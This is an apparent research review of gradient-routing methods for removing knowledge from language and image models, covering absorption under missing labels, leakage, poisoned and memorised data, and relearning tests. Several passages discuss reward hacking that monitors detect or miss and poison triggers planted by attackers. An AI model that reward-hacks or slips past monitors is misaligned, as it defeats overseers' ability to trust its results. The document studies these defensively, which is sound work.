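Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more that is specific to cybersecurity and so lose more when those papers are missing. If they are right, filtering and GRAM should both become more effective as models grow. The trend is less certain because the 2- and 5-billion-parameter models had only one training run per method, and the training procedure changed at the largest size.

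The change concerned gradient accumulation. When a large batch does not fit in memory, the training code processes several small batches, adds up their gradients and then updates the weights once. In the smaller GRAM models, all the small batches in one update followed the same routing rule. At 5 billion parameters, one update could combine core, virology and other batches. To keep core gradients out of the virology module, the code used a detached copy of the module's weights for batches the module was not supposed to learn from. This is the stop-gradient operation from the 2024 code, applied to weights instead of activations.

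In a test with 200 million parameters and an auxiliary factor of 1, mixing the batches raised GRAM's compute ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed its ratio on removed subjects, which went from 0.70 to 0.69. An ordinary model trained on unmixed batches also dropped to 0.76 on retained subjects, so much of the effect may be unrelated to routing, although Roland and colleagues suspect that the problem with unmixed batches is specific to GRAM.

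In the smaller models, Roland and colleagues raised the auxiliary factor to 3 or 4 to compensate for unmixed batches. They kept the high factor in the 5-billion-parameter model, where it was no longer needed, and that model did unusually well on virology. They consider this result an anomaly and expect a lower factor to bring GRAM's results closer to those of filtering again. The fall in the ratio on removed subjects is easier to trust, since the 200-million-parameter test suggests that mixing batches hardly affects that ratio.

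### What stands between GRAM and a deployed model

All these models had only been pretrained. Roland and colleagues do not know whether later training on instructions and human preferences would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. For example, if the later data included answers about virology and training on them updated the core, the core could learn what the module was supposed to hold. They also note that building GRAM into a production system would take considerable work and add complexity that developers may not want.

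The modules are less selective than classifiers. A virology module learns from virology papers in general, so switching it off removes harmless knowledge as well as dangerous knowledge. A classifier can allow a student's question about influenza and block a request to make the virus more transmissible. GRAM could use narrower modules to reduce this problem, but these need more precise labels, and useful knowledge is hard to separate from dangerous knowledge. The developer would still have to decide which users to trust, as Anthropic does with its verification programmes.

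GRAM is more useful for open-weight models, because their users can bypass classifiers but cannot switch on a module that the developer deleted before release. In the experiments, GRAM models with a module removed were about as hard to retrain on its subject as models trained on filtered data. A company that keeps all the modules in one hosted model lacks this protection if the model is stolen, because the stolen copy would include them.

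According to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from the company where most of the research was done, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named GRAM in July 2026 as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. But Anthropic called the results preliminary, and said that GRAM had not been applied to any production model and that it was "not sure it ever will be". As of October 2026, no developer appears to have reported using gradient-routed modules in a deployed model.

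## What happens to data the labels miss

A developer who can label data for routing could delete it instead, and with good labels, deletion is usually the better choice. Filtering is simpler, and in the Wikipedia experiment both filtered models finished with better general knowledge than the SGTM model. Cloud and colleagues raise this objection and answer that routing can still work when the labels cover only part of the forget data. A filter doesn't remove unlabeled forget data, so the whole network learns from it as usual. With gradient routing, the forget parameters are supposed to absorb most of the knowledge in this unlabeled data, so that deleting those parameters removes it from the network. This claim is the main argument for using routing rather than filtering to remove knowledge.

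### How absorption is supposed to work

Cloud and colleagues set out the hypothesis in three steps:

1. Training on the labelled examples creates features in the forget parameters that are useful for a wider range of data.
2. These features also take part in predictions on related examples without a label, and make the errors on them smaller.
3. With smaller errors to correct, the rest of the network does not learn the same features.

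They add that absorption may strengthen the features that cause it, since unlabelled examples can train those features further.

In the two-unit network y = v₁w₁x + v₂w₂x, unit 2 is the forget region, both units start with a contribution of 0.5, and the target is 2. Suppose labelled examples have trained only unit 2, until it contributes 1.3 and the output is 1.8. When the network then trains on the same example without a label, the error is −0.2 instead of the original −1, and the gradient for v₁ shrinks by the same amount, from −1 to −0.2. Unit 2 receives the larger part of this small correction because its weights have grown and each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight in its unit.

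When the error reaches zero, unit 1's contribution has risen from 0.5 to about 0.56, and this is the output left after the developer deletes unit 2. A network trained on filtered data would learn only from the unlabelled examples, using both units, and the developer would delete neither, so its output would be 2.

Two assumptions make absorption look easier here than it is. First, the labelled examples came before the unlabelled one. In real training, the two kinds are mixed from the first step, when the forget parameters have no useful features yet. Second, the unlabelled example was identical to the labelled ones. If it had needed a feature they didn't teach, unit 2 could not have already reduced the error on it.

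### Forest stories with missing labels

Cloud and colleagues first tested absorption on the children's stories about trees and forests. They removed the labels from a random share of the forest stories, so every method treated those stories as retain data. The test stories kept their correct labels.

Once any labels were missing, ERA raised the loss on forest stories more than data filtering, RMU or DEMix did. This was still true after Cloud and colleagues retrained each network on 64 forest stories. ERA also made the network worse at other stories, but did less damage when fewer forest stories had labels.

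DEMix failed unless every forest story had a label. When some labels were missing, deleting the forest MLPs made the network better at predicting forest stories. With half the labels missing, for example, the forest MLPs would train on 40,000 stories and the general MLPs on 360,000, including 40,000 unlabelled forest stories, so the general MLPs end up better at forest stories than the forest MLPs.

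The second step of absorption cannot happen in DEMix because an unlabelled forest story passes only through the general MLPs. The forest MLPs do not run, so they cannot reduce the error. The general MLPs therefore get the full gradient and learn about forests.

ERA may have outperformed filtering partly because its strongest masks in this experiment reversed the gradient, which filtering does not do. The reversal could have undone some of what the unlabelled stories taught the original neurons about words such as *tree*. SGTM provides cleaner evidence for absorption because its masks only set gradients to zero.

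### Spanish stories in a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They had translated the English stories with another language model, Claude 3 Haiku, so they knew every story's correct label and could choose exactly how many labels to hide. The training set had 466 million English tokens and 718 million Spanish ones. Spanish takes more tokens because the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, was built mainly for English. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each of the 12 blocks for Spanish. Both languages could update the token embeddings, since many tokens appear only in Spanish.

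A random quarter of the English stories trained only the retain parameters. The other English stories and any unlabelled Spanish stories trained the whole network. The filtered models trained on the same text without the labelled Spanish stories.

When even a small share of the Spanish stories lacked labels, the filtered model's loss on Spanish fell sharply. SGTM's Spanish loss fell much more slowly, changing little until more than 20% of the Spanish stories lacked labels, and it was higher than the filtered model's at every error rate that Shilov and colleagues tested. SGTM's English loss was also higher throughout, so it removed more Spanish than filtering did but was somewhat worse at the language it was meant to keep.

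To distinguish the removal of Spanish from general weakness, as in the Wikipedia test, Shilov and colleagues compared the models throughout training, with 1% of the Spanish stories (about 7 million tokens) left unlabelled. SGTM's final English loss matched the filtered model's loss 80% of the way through training. But at any given English loss, SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than the filtered model. Its final Spanish loss was almost equal to that of a model trained with a perfect filter, which had seen no Spanish.

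This is strong evidence that routing tolerates missing labels, but the task is easy. Nearly every word shows which language a story is in, and a Spanish sentence needs many features that English sentences never use. Spanish also made up about 60% of the training tokens, so even with 40% of it unlabelled, more than 400 million labelled tokens trained the forget parameters. Hazardous knowledge would be much rarer and harder to distinguish from the surrounding text.

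### Measuring leakage

A higher loss on Spanish does not say how much the retained network learned from the unlabelled stories. Shilov and colleagues therefore measured leakage, which compares an SGTM model after ablation with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish:

leakage = F_ordinary / F_unlabelled

F_unlabelled is the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run. F_ordinary is the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model trained on the same English text would need to reach the same Spanish loss. To find F_ordinary, Shilov and colleagues trained a series of ordinary models with increasing amounts of Spanish and interpolated between the two closest results.

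In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

The retained network had learned as much from the unlabelled stories as ordinary training would teach it from 0.7% of them.

Data filtering always has a leakage of 1, because the model trains normally on everything the filter misses. This SGTM result used labels for 80% of the Spanish text. To match it, a filter would have to catch at least 99.87% of the Spanish text, missing no more than 965,000 of the 718 million tokens.

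For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as the unlabelled share rose to 40%. Even if leakage were constant, the retained network would learn more in total as the amount of unlabelled text grew. At 40%, a leakage of 0.02 would be equivalent to ordinary training on nearly 6 million tokens.

These figures may be somewhat too low. Shilov and colleagues calibrated their other losses but skipped this step for the leakage measurements to simplify the comparison between model sizes. Without calibration, an SGTM model's Spanish loss can be high partly because deletion distorted its probabilities, so the model appears to have learned from fewer Spanish tokens than it did.

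Low leakage also does not prove that the retain parameters have learned no Spanish. They might hold features that work only in combination with the forget parameters. Deleting the forget parameters would disable these features without removing them, and fine-tuning on a little Spanish could then quickly restore the model's Spanish, so relearning tests are needed alongside the leakage measurement.

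### Does leakage fall as models grow?

Shilov and colleagues repeated the measurement on models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters. Whatever the unlabelled share, the larger models had lower leakage. They contrast this with data filtering, where leakage is 1 at any size. They also cite evidence that the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, which would make a filter's mistakes relatively more dangerous in larger models.

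The trend covers only an eightfold range of very small models, and several things changed along with model size. The amount of training text grew in proportion, so the largest model trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest. Leakage is measured as a fraction of the unlabelled text, so it would have fallen by a factor of eight even if every model had learned the equivalent of the same number of Spanish tokens. If a constant number of harmful examples is enough to influence a model, as in the work on malicious data, the absolute amount that leaks matters more than the fraction.

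The reserved region was 64 neurons per MLP in every model, so its share of each MLP fell from 12.5% in the smallest model to 3% in the largest. The larger models still had lower leakage, which is encouraging. But they also had more training text and a smaller reserved share, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

### GRAM with half the labels

The largest pretraining test with deliberately missing labels used a 400-million-parameter GRAM model. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their mixture of general text, virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, including half of the general text. Filtering and the LoRA version treated all unlabelled data as general text. GRAM instead ran the core and all four modules on unlabelled batches and updated all of them.

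These are the compute ratios with every module switched off, or, for filtering, of a single model trained without the labelled sensitive text:

| Method | General text | Sensitive subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA branches | 0.99 | 0.85 |

A model trained with half of the sensitive text filtered out still predicted these subjects as well as an ordinary model did after 85% of its training. GRAM reduced that figure to 60%, but made the model slightly worse at predicting general text. A perfectly filtered model scored only 0.92 on general text, below the scores of all three methods, probably because papers on virology or cybersecurity also help a model predict other text.

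The LoRA result fits the explanation for DEMix's failure. The LoRA base model trains on the unlabelled virology data before the virology adapter exists, so the adapter cannot absorb any of it.

GRAM's general score remained at 0.96 after the modules were removed, so the modules must have learned proportionally more from the sensitive subjects than from the rest. All four trained on all the unlabelled text, so removing them might otherwise have hurt every subject equally.

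Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption but did not test this directly, and they list it as an open question. They also had to change the architecture to get good performance, shrinking each module from 10% of an ordinary MLP's width to 1.25%, and the core MLP to 95%. GRAM also drew batches from the sensitive subjects at three or four times their share of the data, compared with one or two times for the LoRA version. The extra labelled batches probably helped its modules specialise early.

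Roland and colleagues measured only the version with all modules off, so it is unknown how well a vaccine laboratory's version would work if half the virology papers had no label. The experiments with up to 5 billion parameters all used complete labels, so there is also no scaling trend for partial labels beyond this model.

### When the labels catch too much

The classifier can also make the opposite error, a false positive, by labelling a retain example as forget data. In the bilingual test, this would be an English story labelled as Spanish. Shilov and colleagues simulated classifiers with many combinations of false positives and missed Spanish stories, and compared SGTM with filtering for each.

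Unless the classifier caught every Spanish story, SGTM usually ended with a much higher Spanish loss than filtering. The gap was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish stories. SGTM's English loss was also higher than filtering's for most classifiers, but this gap shrank as the classifiers became less accurate.

Absorption does not help with false positives. Under SGTM, an English story labelled as Spanish updates only the forget parameters, so ablation deletes whatever the model learned from it. Filtering also removes the story from training. SGTM's disadvantage on English probably shrinks partly because a poor classifier also leaves the filtered model with less English text.

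For a developer, the main benefit of routing may be that fewer harmless documents get flagged. A classifier that must catch nearly all hazardous text will also flag a lot of harmless text, as the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* did. Developers who filter their data have to accept this, because every missed document trains the whole model. A missed document does less harm under routing, so the developer can set a stricter threshold for flagging.

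This advice depends on keeping missed documents out of the group that trains only the retain parameters, because absorption cannot happen there. In all these simulations, that group contained only genuine English.

### Labels that miss one kind of content

In most of these experiments, labels were missing regardless of content. The labelled Spanish stories were a fair sample of all the Spanish stories, so features learned from them were bound to help with the rest. Real classifiers make systematic errors. For example, one might catch every article about viruses and miss every article about bacterial toxins. The forget parameters would then learn features for viruses, which may not help much with toxins, and the retain parameters would have to learn whatever those features don't cover.

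The experiments divide as follows:

| Experiment | Data with labels | Data without labels |
|---|---|---|
| ERA, forest stories | A random share | The other forest stories |
| SGTM, Spanish stories | A random share | The other Spanish stories |
| GRAM, four subjects | Half of all text | The other half, whatever its subject |
| GRAFT, fine-tuning on coding tasks | A random 20% of the reward hacks | The other 80% |
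| SGTM, Wikipedia | Articles mainly about biology | Biology in articles on other topics |
| Virology, 2024 | 20 tokens | All other words about virology |
| GRAFT, reinforcement learning | Hacks the monitor can recognise | Other forms of hacking |

The Wikipedia test most resembles the problem that developers of language models face. The classifier made its own mistakes, and the biology it missed differed from the biology it caught because the missed material was in articles about medicine, farming or the environment. SGTM still removed more biology than either filter. But nobody knows how much biology those articles contain, so Shilov and colleagues could not measure leakage in this test.

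The virology test had much narrower labels, since Cloud and colleagues masked gradients only where the model predicted one of 20 tokens. Deleting the reserved neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on the biology texts that come with the WMDP questions and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages, so those neurons evidently held much more than virology. Cloud and colleagues then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web pages and retrained it briefly on two of the biology texts.

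After this, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the biology texts, compared with 0.03 on web pages. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation only reduced the biology figure to 0.17. Most of the effect therefore fell on words that had never had a mask, as absorption predicts. But the remaining increase is small, and a difference in average loss does not show which knowledge the model lost. In the California experiment, related words also appeared near the reserved dimension, but there was no unrouted model for comparison.

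In their reinforcement learning experiments, Ward and colleagues deliberately used monitors that never recognise certain forms of hacking. They note that GRAFT can fail if what the forget adapter learns from detected hacks does not carry over to undetected ones. The same condition applies to pretraining, but no experiment has yet measured how leakage changes with the similarity between the missed text and the labelled text.

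### Do unlabelled data mostly train the forget parameters?

All the results so far measure what a model can do after ablation. Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption inside the network. They took a bilingual SGTM model trained with complete labels, gave it test stories in both languages without any masks, and recorded the gradients. For each story and each group of parameters θ, they calculated the relative gradient norm:

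|∇θ| / |θ|

Here |∇θ| is the overall size of the group's gradient and |θ| is the overall size of its weights. Dividing by |θ| makes small and large groups comparable.

Spanish stories gave larger relative gradients in the forget parameters than in the retain parameters, and English stories did the reverse. The forget parameters also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English. In the retain parameters, English stories produced somewhat larger gradients than Spanish stories, but the two distributions largely overlapped.

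Shilov and colleagues take these results as confirmation that absorption occurs. That seems too strong, because the result is weak for the retain parameters, which matter most. The developer deletes the forget parameters, so removal depends on how little the retain parameters learn from unlabelled Spanish. The retain parameters' gradients from Spanish were about as large as those from English, the language they are supposed to learn.

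Shilov and colleagues acknowledge an apparent conflict with their loss measurements, in which leaving up to 20% of the Spanish stories unlabelled hardly weakened the removal. They suggest, though they did not measure this, that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. For example, gradients from different Spanish stories might point in different directions and largely cancel out, or English training might reverse them.

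The measurement has two other weaknesses. It was taken on a model that had already separated the languages with the help of complete labels, so it does not show how unlabelled stories affect the model early in training, when the separation is still forming. A small relative norm can also correspond to a large absolute change. The retain parameters far outnumber the forget parameters, so they can receive a smaller gradient relative to their weights and still change more overall.

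Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their small reinforcement learning environments but did not find a strong separation between the two adapters, and they call their evidence for absorption weak. They mention these exploratory runs without giving figures. Their set-up was also very different, with two adapters of equal size on a frozen pretrained model. The results are a reason to be cautious about generalizing the pattern, but they do not refute what Shilov and colleagues found.

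Ward and colleagues also use *absorption* more narrowly than the 2024 paper does, to mean that the forget parameters take a larger share of each update. They use *inoculation* to mean that the forget parameters already make the unwanted behaviour likely, so an unlabelled example produces a smaller error and a smaller update to the retain parameters. The two-unit network showed both effects, and the smaller error accounted for most of the protection. Comparing gradients between two groups of parameters can detect a shift in their shares, but not a reduction that affects both groups equally. Weak separation is therefore compatible with the three steps that Cloud and colleagues describe.

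Inoculation by a fixed adapter does not seem to fully explain why the retain adapter learns less from unlabelled hacks. In their fine-tuning experiment, Ward and colleagues trained a forget adapter on the labelled hacks, then froze it while the retain adapter learned from the rest of the data. GRAFT, whose forget adapter keeps learning from unlabelled examples, did better, though each method was trained only once. In reinforcement learning, another possible explanation is that a model already earning high rewards from detected hacks may never try the undetected ones.

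A more direct test would change only whether the forget parameters run on unlabelled forget data. If absorption explains the low leakage in the bilingual model, switching those parameters off for the unlabelled Spanish stories should sharply increase leakage. Results from DEMix and the LoRA branches suggest this would happen, but those methods differ from ERA and GRAM in several other ways.

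## Isolating memorised text and corrupted examples

Two methods from 2025 also control which weights an example may train, but the data they isolate need not share a topic. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) isolates passages that a language model learns word for word because they appear many times in its training text. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) isolates incorrect training examples, such as mislabelled images.

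Both methods switch off some neurons in the forward pass, as SGTM does when it trains on retain data, rather than masking gradients directly. Which neurons they switch off depends on the example.

### Why memorised text is hard to remove

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) describes a common test for memorisation. Researchers prompt a model with the first k tokens of a training sequence, for example 32 or 50, and have it generate the most likely token at each step. The sequence counts as memorised if the model's next k tokens match the original exactly. Such memorisation can expose private or copyrighted text.

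One way to remove memorised text from a trained model is to find the neurons responsible and delete them. To see when this works, Ghosal and colleagues trained a transformer with 344 million parameters on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 more repeated 128 times each. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons to delete.

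The better method, integrated gradients, removed the memorised text in the random-string version with little damage to the model, but was much less effective on the ordinary stories. With both methods, removing ordinary stories did more harm to the model's predictions on new stories. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the model memorises natural text with the same components it uses for language in general. They call this overlap mechanistic entanglement.

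They also give a mathematical reason. In simple networks, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose memorising a story means raising one output by 1, and each feature involved has the value 1 for that story. The network could put a weight of 1 on a feature that no other story has, which adds 1 to the sum of squares. Or it could instead add 0.25 to the weights of four features that many stories share, which adds only 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 if those weights start near zero. Training therefore favours the shared features, and undoing the change affects every story that uses them.

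Ghosal and colleagues' results show that removal is difficult but don't show that it is impossible. They call entanglement inherent to current training methods, but their proof covers a two-layer linear network under strong assumptions, and they tested only two removal methods.

### Neurons tied to individual examples

Both Memorization Sinks and REM build on example-tied dropout, which Maini, Mozer and colleagues developed for image classifiers in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). They gave 10% of the training images random wrong labels, which a network can only learn by memorising because nothing in the images predicts them. In a network trained normally, switching off about 5 neurons or channels was enough to change the prediction for a mislabelled image, compared with about 16 for a correctly labelled one.

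This suggested that memorisation needs only a small part of the network, so Maini and colleagues set aside specific neurons for it. In each layer, some neurons are always on, and each training image also has its own small set of extra neurons that are on only for that image. After training, the researchers switch off all the extra neurons.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this cut how often the network reproduced the wrong labels from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, but accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Most of the correctly labelled images that the network now got wrong were ambiguous or unusual. The method also removes useful memorisation.

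### How Memorization Sinks works

Ghosal and colleagues first tried a strict form of gradient routing on the children's stories. In every MLP, repeated stories updated only a reserved group of neurons, and all other stories updated only the remaining neurons. Even before any neurons were deleted, the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model. Deleting the reserved neurons made its predictions even worse, and the harm from deletion grew as training went on.

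The repeated stories made up 12,800 of the 32,800 stories the model processed, so the general neurons could not learn from 39% of the training data. The general neurons had also always run alongside the reserved neurons and had come to depend on them. The test did not use ERA's or SGTM's remedy for this dependence.

Memorization Sinks instead lets every story train most of the network. In the small experiment, 70% of the neurons in each MLP are shared and always on, and the other 30% are the sinks. Each story's identification number determines a random 30% of the sinks, and only those run every time the model trains on that story. There are far fewer sinks than stories, so each sink serves many stories. After training, the developer deletes all the sinks.

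The shared neurons could still memorise a repeated story. The method relies on other stories to undo this. General features help with many stories, so training keeps reinforcing them, but the exact wording of one story helps with no other and fades between repetitions. It fades more slowly in the sinks because fewer other stories change them. In simplified form, the analysis by Ghosal and colleagues gives the score that a group of neurons adds to the memorised next token as

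γ · [k(1 − c) − q(N − k)εc]

Here γ is the learning rate, N is the number of training steps, and k is the number of steps on the repeated story. c is the probability the model gives the memorised token, and ε measures how similar the neurons' activations are on other stories. The group is active on a fraction q of the other stories, where q is 1 for the shared neurons and 0.3 for the sinks.

Suppose the story returns every 40 steps, c is 0.05 and ε is 0.4. Each repetition adds 0.95γ to the score from either group. The 39 steps in between remove 0.78γ from the shared neurons but only 0.23γ from the sinks, so the sinks keep about four times as much. Once the sinks predict the story well, the shared neurons also have less error to learn from, much as in absorption.

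Ghosal and colleagues tested part of this account by tracking one story that appeared in training every 40 steps. Late in training, an ordinary model's training loss on the story kept swinging widely as the model learned and forgot it. With sinks, the loss swung less and stayed lower.

### What remains after deleting the sinks

An ordinary model's loss on the 100 repeated stories was almost zero. Without its sinks, the Memorization Sinks model's loss on them was about 66% as high as that of a model that had not memorised them, so some memorisation remained. On new stories, it did about as well as the ordinary model and better than a model that had never trained on the repeated stories.

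The larger experiments used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a general pretraining dataset, and a small part was 5,000 children's stories that the models saw repeatedly. With ordinary training, the loss on these stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of this gap. On new stories, the models performed similarly to models trained ordinarily with repetition, and at least as well as models trained on each story once.

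Closing half the gap can still leave a lot of text memorised. If the loss were 2.0 on new stories and close to 0 on repeated ones, closing half the gap would raise the loss on repeated stories to about 1.0. The model would then typically give the correct next token in a repeated story a probability of 37%, compared with 14% in a new one. Ghosal and colleagues report losses but do not test whether the models can still reproduce passages word for word. They leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

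A developer could also prevent much of this memorisation by deleting duplicates before training. Memorization Sinks is useful when repetition helps, for example when a developer repeats a small set of texts from a rare field to give that field more weight.

The method does not need labels for the repeated documents. In the larger experiments, a hash function computed each document's number from its tokens, so exact copies always got the same sinks, but copies that differ by a single word would usually get different ones. In the small experiment, the method still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong number, but it isolated memorisation less well when 50% did. Web pages often carry the same article with different headers, so a practical version would probably need to group near-copies.

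The method broke down when 70% of the sinks were switched on for each story instead of 30%. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to too little protection from other stories. Smaller models also lost more general performance.

### Redirecting corrupted examples after training

REM starts with a trained model. Suppose a developer discovers that some of the training images were mislabelled or tampered with by an attacker, but can identify only some of the bad images. Retraining without those would not solve the problem, because the model would learn the same mistakes from the bad images that remained. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods degrade rapidly when developers have identified less than 80% of the corrupted data.

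REM has four steps:

1. It adds new neurons or channels with random starting weights to the trained network.
2. It suppresses the wrong labels in the original weights, using only the identified images. For this it uses an existing unlearning method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), which also damages the model's general accuracy.
3. It repairs this damage by fine-tuning the expanded network on the whole training set, including the corrupted images. All the identified images use the same random 20% of the new neurons, while every other image gets its own random 20%. Meanwhile, NPO keeps suppressing the wrong labels in the original weights.
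4. It deletes the new neurons.

The neurons shared by the identified images learn the corruption. An unidentified corrupted image has a random mask, so on average it uses a fifth of these neurons. If they already produce the wrong label, training pushes the original weights less to relearn it.

Schoepf and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with 1,000 corrupted training images, of which they identified between 10% and 100%. They used three kinds of corruption, which differ in how much the bad examples have in common. From least to most regular, these were random wrong labels, labels swapped between two classes, and a poison trigger, which is a visual pattern added to images that all received the same wrong label.

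They measured accuracy on the corrupted images, judged by the true labels, and on clean test images, then multiplied the two. These are the averages over all three corruptions and all ten identification rates for a ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Corrupted images | Clean images | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 73.4 |
| Example-tied dropout, then NPO | 77.5% | 87.0% | 67.1 |
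| NPO | 64.8% | 87.6% | 56.4 |
| Example-tied dropout alone | 57.0% | 88.0% | 50.1 |
| Retraining without the identified images | 53.6% | 90.5% | 48.5 |
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% | 31.7 |

REM also had the highest score, 73.3, with a vision transformer on photographs of house numbers. Its lead was smaller there because gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the identified images, scored 67.1.

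The averages include some difficult cases. In three runs with random wrong labels and half the bad images identified, REM classified 75% to 77% of the corrupted images correctly. In a run with the poison trigger, again with half the bad images identified, the original part of the network at first gave the attacker's label to 99% of the corrupted images. After five passes through the training set, that share had fallen to about 10%, the rate expected by chance.

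### How much redirection contributes

The main results use an original network with half the usual capacity, leaving the other half for the new neurons. A smaller network memorises less. With a full-sized original network, both methods did worse, but REM still led NPO by 59.7 to 47.2.

A test by Schoepf and colleagues suggests that redirection matters less on average than they claim when they call it essential. When they replaced it with ordinary fine-tuning on the images not identified as corrupted, and kept suppressing the wrong labels, the combined score was 69.8. REM scored 3.6 points higher, with standard errors of 1.4 and 1.9. Most of REM's 17-point lead over NPO alone therefore came from repairing the model while continuing to suppress the wrong labels. Redirection could still matter more for particular kinds of corruption.

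REM took 10.7% as long as the original training, compared with 0.2% for NPO. It also needs the complete training set, which *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) points out can be unavailable for legal or practical reasons. Schoepf and colleagues expect the method to carry over to language models, but all their experiments are on images.

### How these methods differ from routing by topic

The three approaches need different information and leave different weights open to the data they isolate:

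| | SGTM | Memorization Sinks | REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the mask | Topic label from a classifier | Document number from a hash | List of known bad examples |
| When it applies | Pretraining | Pretraining | After ordinary training |
| Weights that isolated data can train besides those deleted | Normalisation layers | Attention, embeddings and shared neurons | All original weights, with suppression of known errors |

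Topic-based routing can also start from a trained model, as REX does, but REX still needs text labelled by topic.

In their Wikipedia comparison, Shilov and colleagues found that one of the looser SGTM variants, with shared attention layers and output weights, had a worse trade-off than data filtering. They describe this variant as closely resembling Memorization Sinks. The choice of shared weights explains the result, which might seem to count against Memorization Sinks.

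However, this variant sent all biology articles to the same 64 neurons in each block, whereas Memorization Sinks chooses neurons separately for each document. The tasks also differed. Thousands of biology articles contain overlapping facts, so training on each one reinforces what the shared weights have learned from the others. Other documents don't reinforce the exact wording of a repeated document, so it can fade from the shared weights between repetitions.

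The REM experiments support the same conclusion. Example-tied dropout worked well against random wrong labels but failed against the poison trigger, because the always-on neurons learned the pattern that the poisoned images shared. Texts on a single topic also share patterns.

The two tasks also have different goals. If a biology textbook appears many times in the training data, Memorization Sinks should remove its exact sentences but keep the biology, whereas SGTM fails if any biology remains in the shared weights. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that their method could isolate whole subjects if topic labels replaced the document numbers. The Wikipedia result is evidence that this would not work, at least while the attention layers and output weights remain shared.

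## Whether the removal survives further training

Leakage describes a network just after ablation, but anyone with a copy of the weights can later fine-tune them on the missing subject. In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the ablated network on some forget data, then measure how much its performance recovers on forget data it did not train on.

### How a network can fail on a subject it still knows

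Suppose a network computes y = v · (w · x), where x is the input, w is a list of 1,000 weights, and v is a single output weight. Training has set w so that w · x = 1 for every forget example, which is also the correct output. An unlearning method sets v to 0. The output falls to 0 on every forget example, so the network scores as badly as one that never learned the subject.

Fine-tuning on one forget example is enough to reverse this. With the loss ½(y − 1)² and a step size of 0.1, each step closes a tenth of the gap between y and 1 even if w does not change, so y reaches 0.88 after 20 steps. It also reaches 0.88 on all the other forget examples, because w still responds to them. A network that had never trained on the subject would also have to learn the 1,000 weights in w, and one example could not teach it enough to handle the other forget examples.

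Post-hoc unlearning can leave a network in this state because a small change to a few weights is often enough to make it perform badly. Deleting neurons after ordinary training carries a similar risk. Cloud and colleagues cite a study in which pruned models relearned the missing concept very quickly, perhaps because it is hard to find the right neurons in a trained network. Gradient routing avoids that search, but it too may leave features like w in the retain parameters.

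A model trained on data that excludes a subject can still learn it through further training. A removal method should therefore be compared with a filtered model that is equally good at everything else. The method meets this standard if its model relearns the subject no faster than the filtered model learns it.

The amount of retraining text affects what a test can show. A handful of examples cannot teach a whole subject, so a large recovery suggests that the knowledge was still there. With millions of tokens, the network learns much of the subject afresh, and the test measures what it costs to put the knowledge back. The budgets differ enormously:

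| Method and forget data | Model size (parameters) | Forget text used for retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ERA, forest stories | 28 million | 64 stories, at most 16,000 tokens |
| Token routing, virology | 0.7 billion | 2 passages, for 20 steps |
| GRAM, story topics | 26 million | 128 sequences per topic, about 33,000 tokens |
| GRAM, sensitive subjects | 50 million to 5 billion | 512 sequences per subject, about 500,000 tokens |
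| SGTM, Wikipedia biology | 254 million | 92 million tokens |

In the ERA, virology and GRAM tests, the researchers fixed the amount of text in advance and recorded the lowest loss the network reached, as if the attacker had stopped at the best moment. Shilov and colleagues instead kept training the SGTM model until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

### Recovery from a few examples

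The 64 stories in the ERA test were less than 0.1% of the 80,000 forest stories in the training set. With every forest story labelled, the filtered network resisted retraining best, while RMU lost most of its effect. The ERA network ended with a higher forest loss than the RMU network, but its loss had also been higher before the ablation, because the masks had weakened the network overall. When Cloud and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each network with itself before the removal, ERA's lasting effect was only about as large as RMU's. Applying RMU to the ERA network worked better than either method alone.

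With perfect labels, the 2024 method did not remove knowledge more durably than ordinary unlearning. It had an advantage only when some labels were missing, and this advantage remained after retraining.

GRAM did better on its own children's stories. Roland and colleagues switched off the modules for the removed topics and retrained the network for 75 steps. They compared it with filtering, with the branched models and with MaxEnt, a post-hoc method that fine-tunes a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over possible next tokens on forget data. The compute ratio is 1 for a model that predicts a topic as well as an ordinary model trained on everything:

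| Method | Core stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
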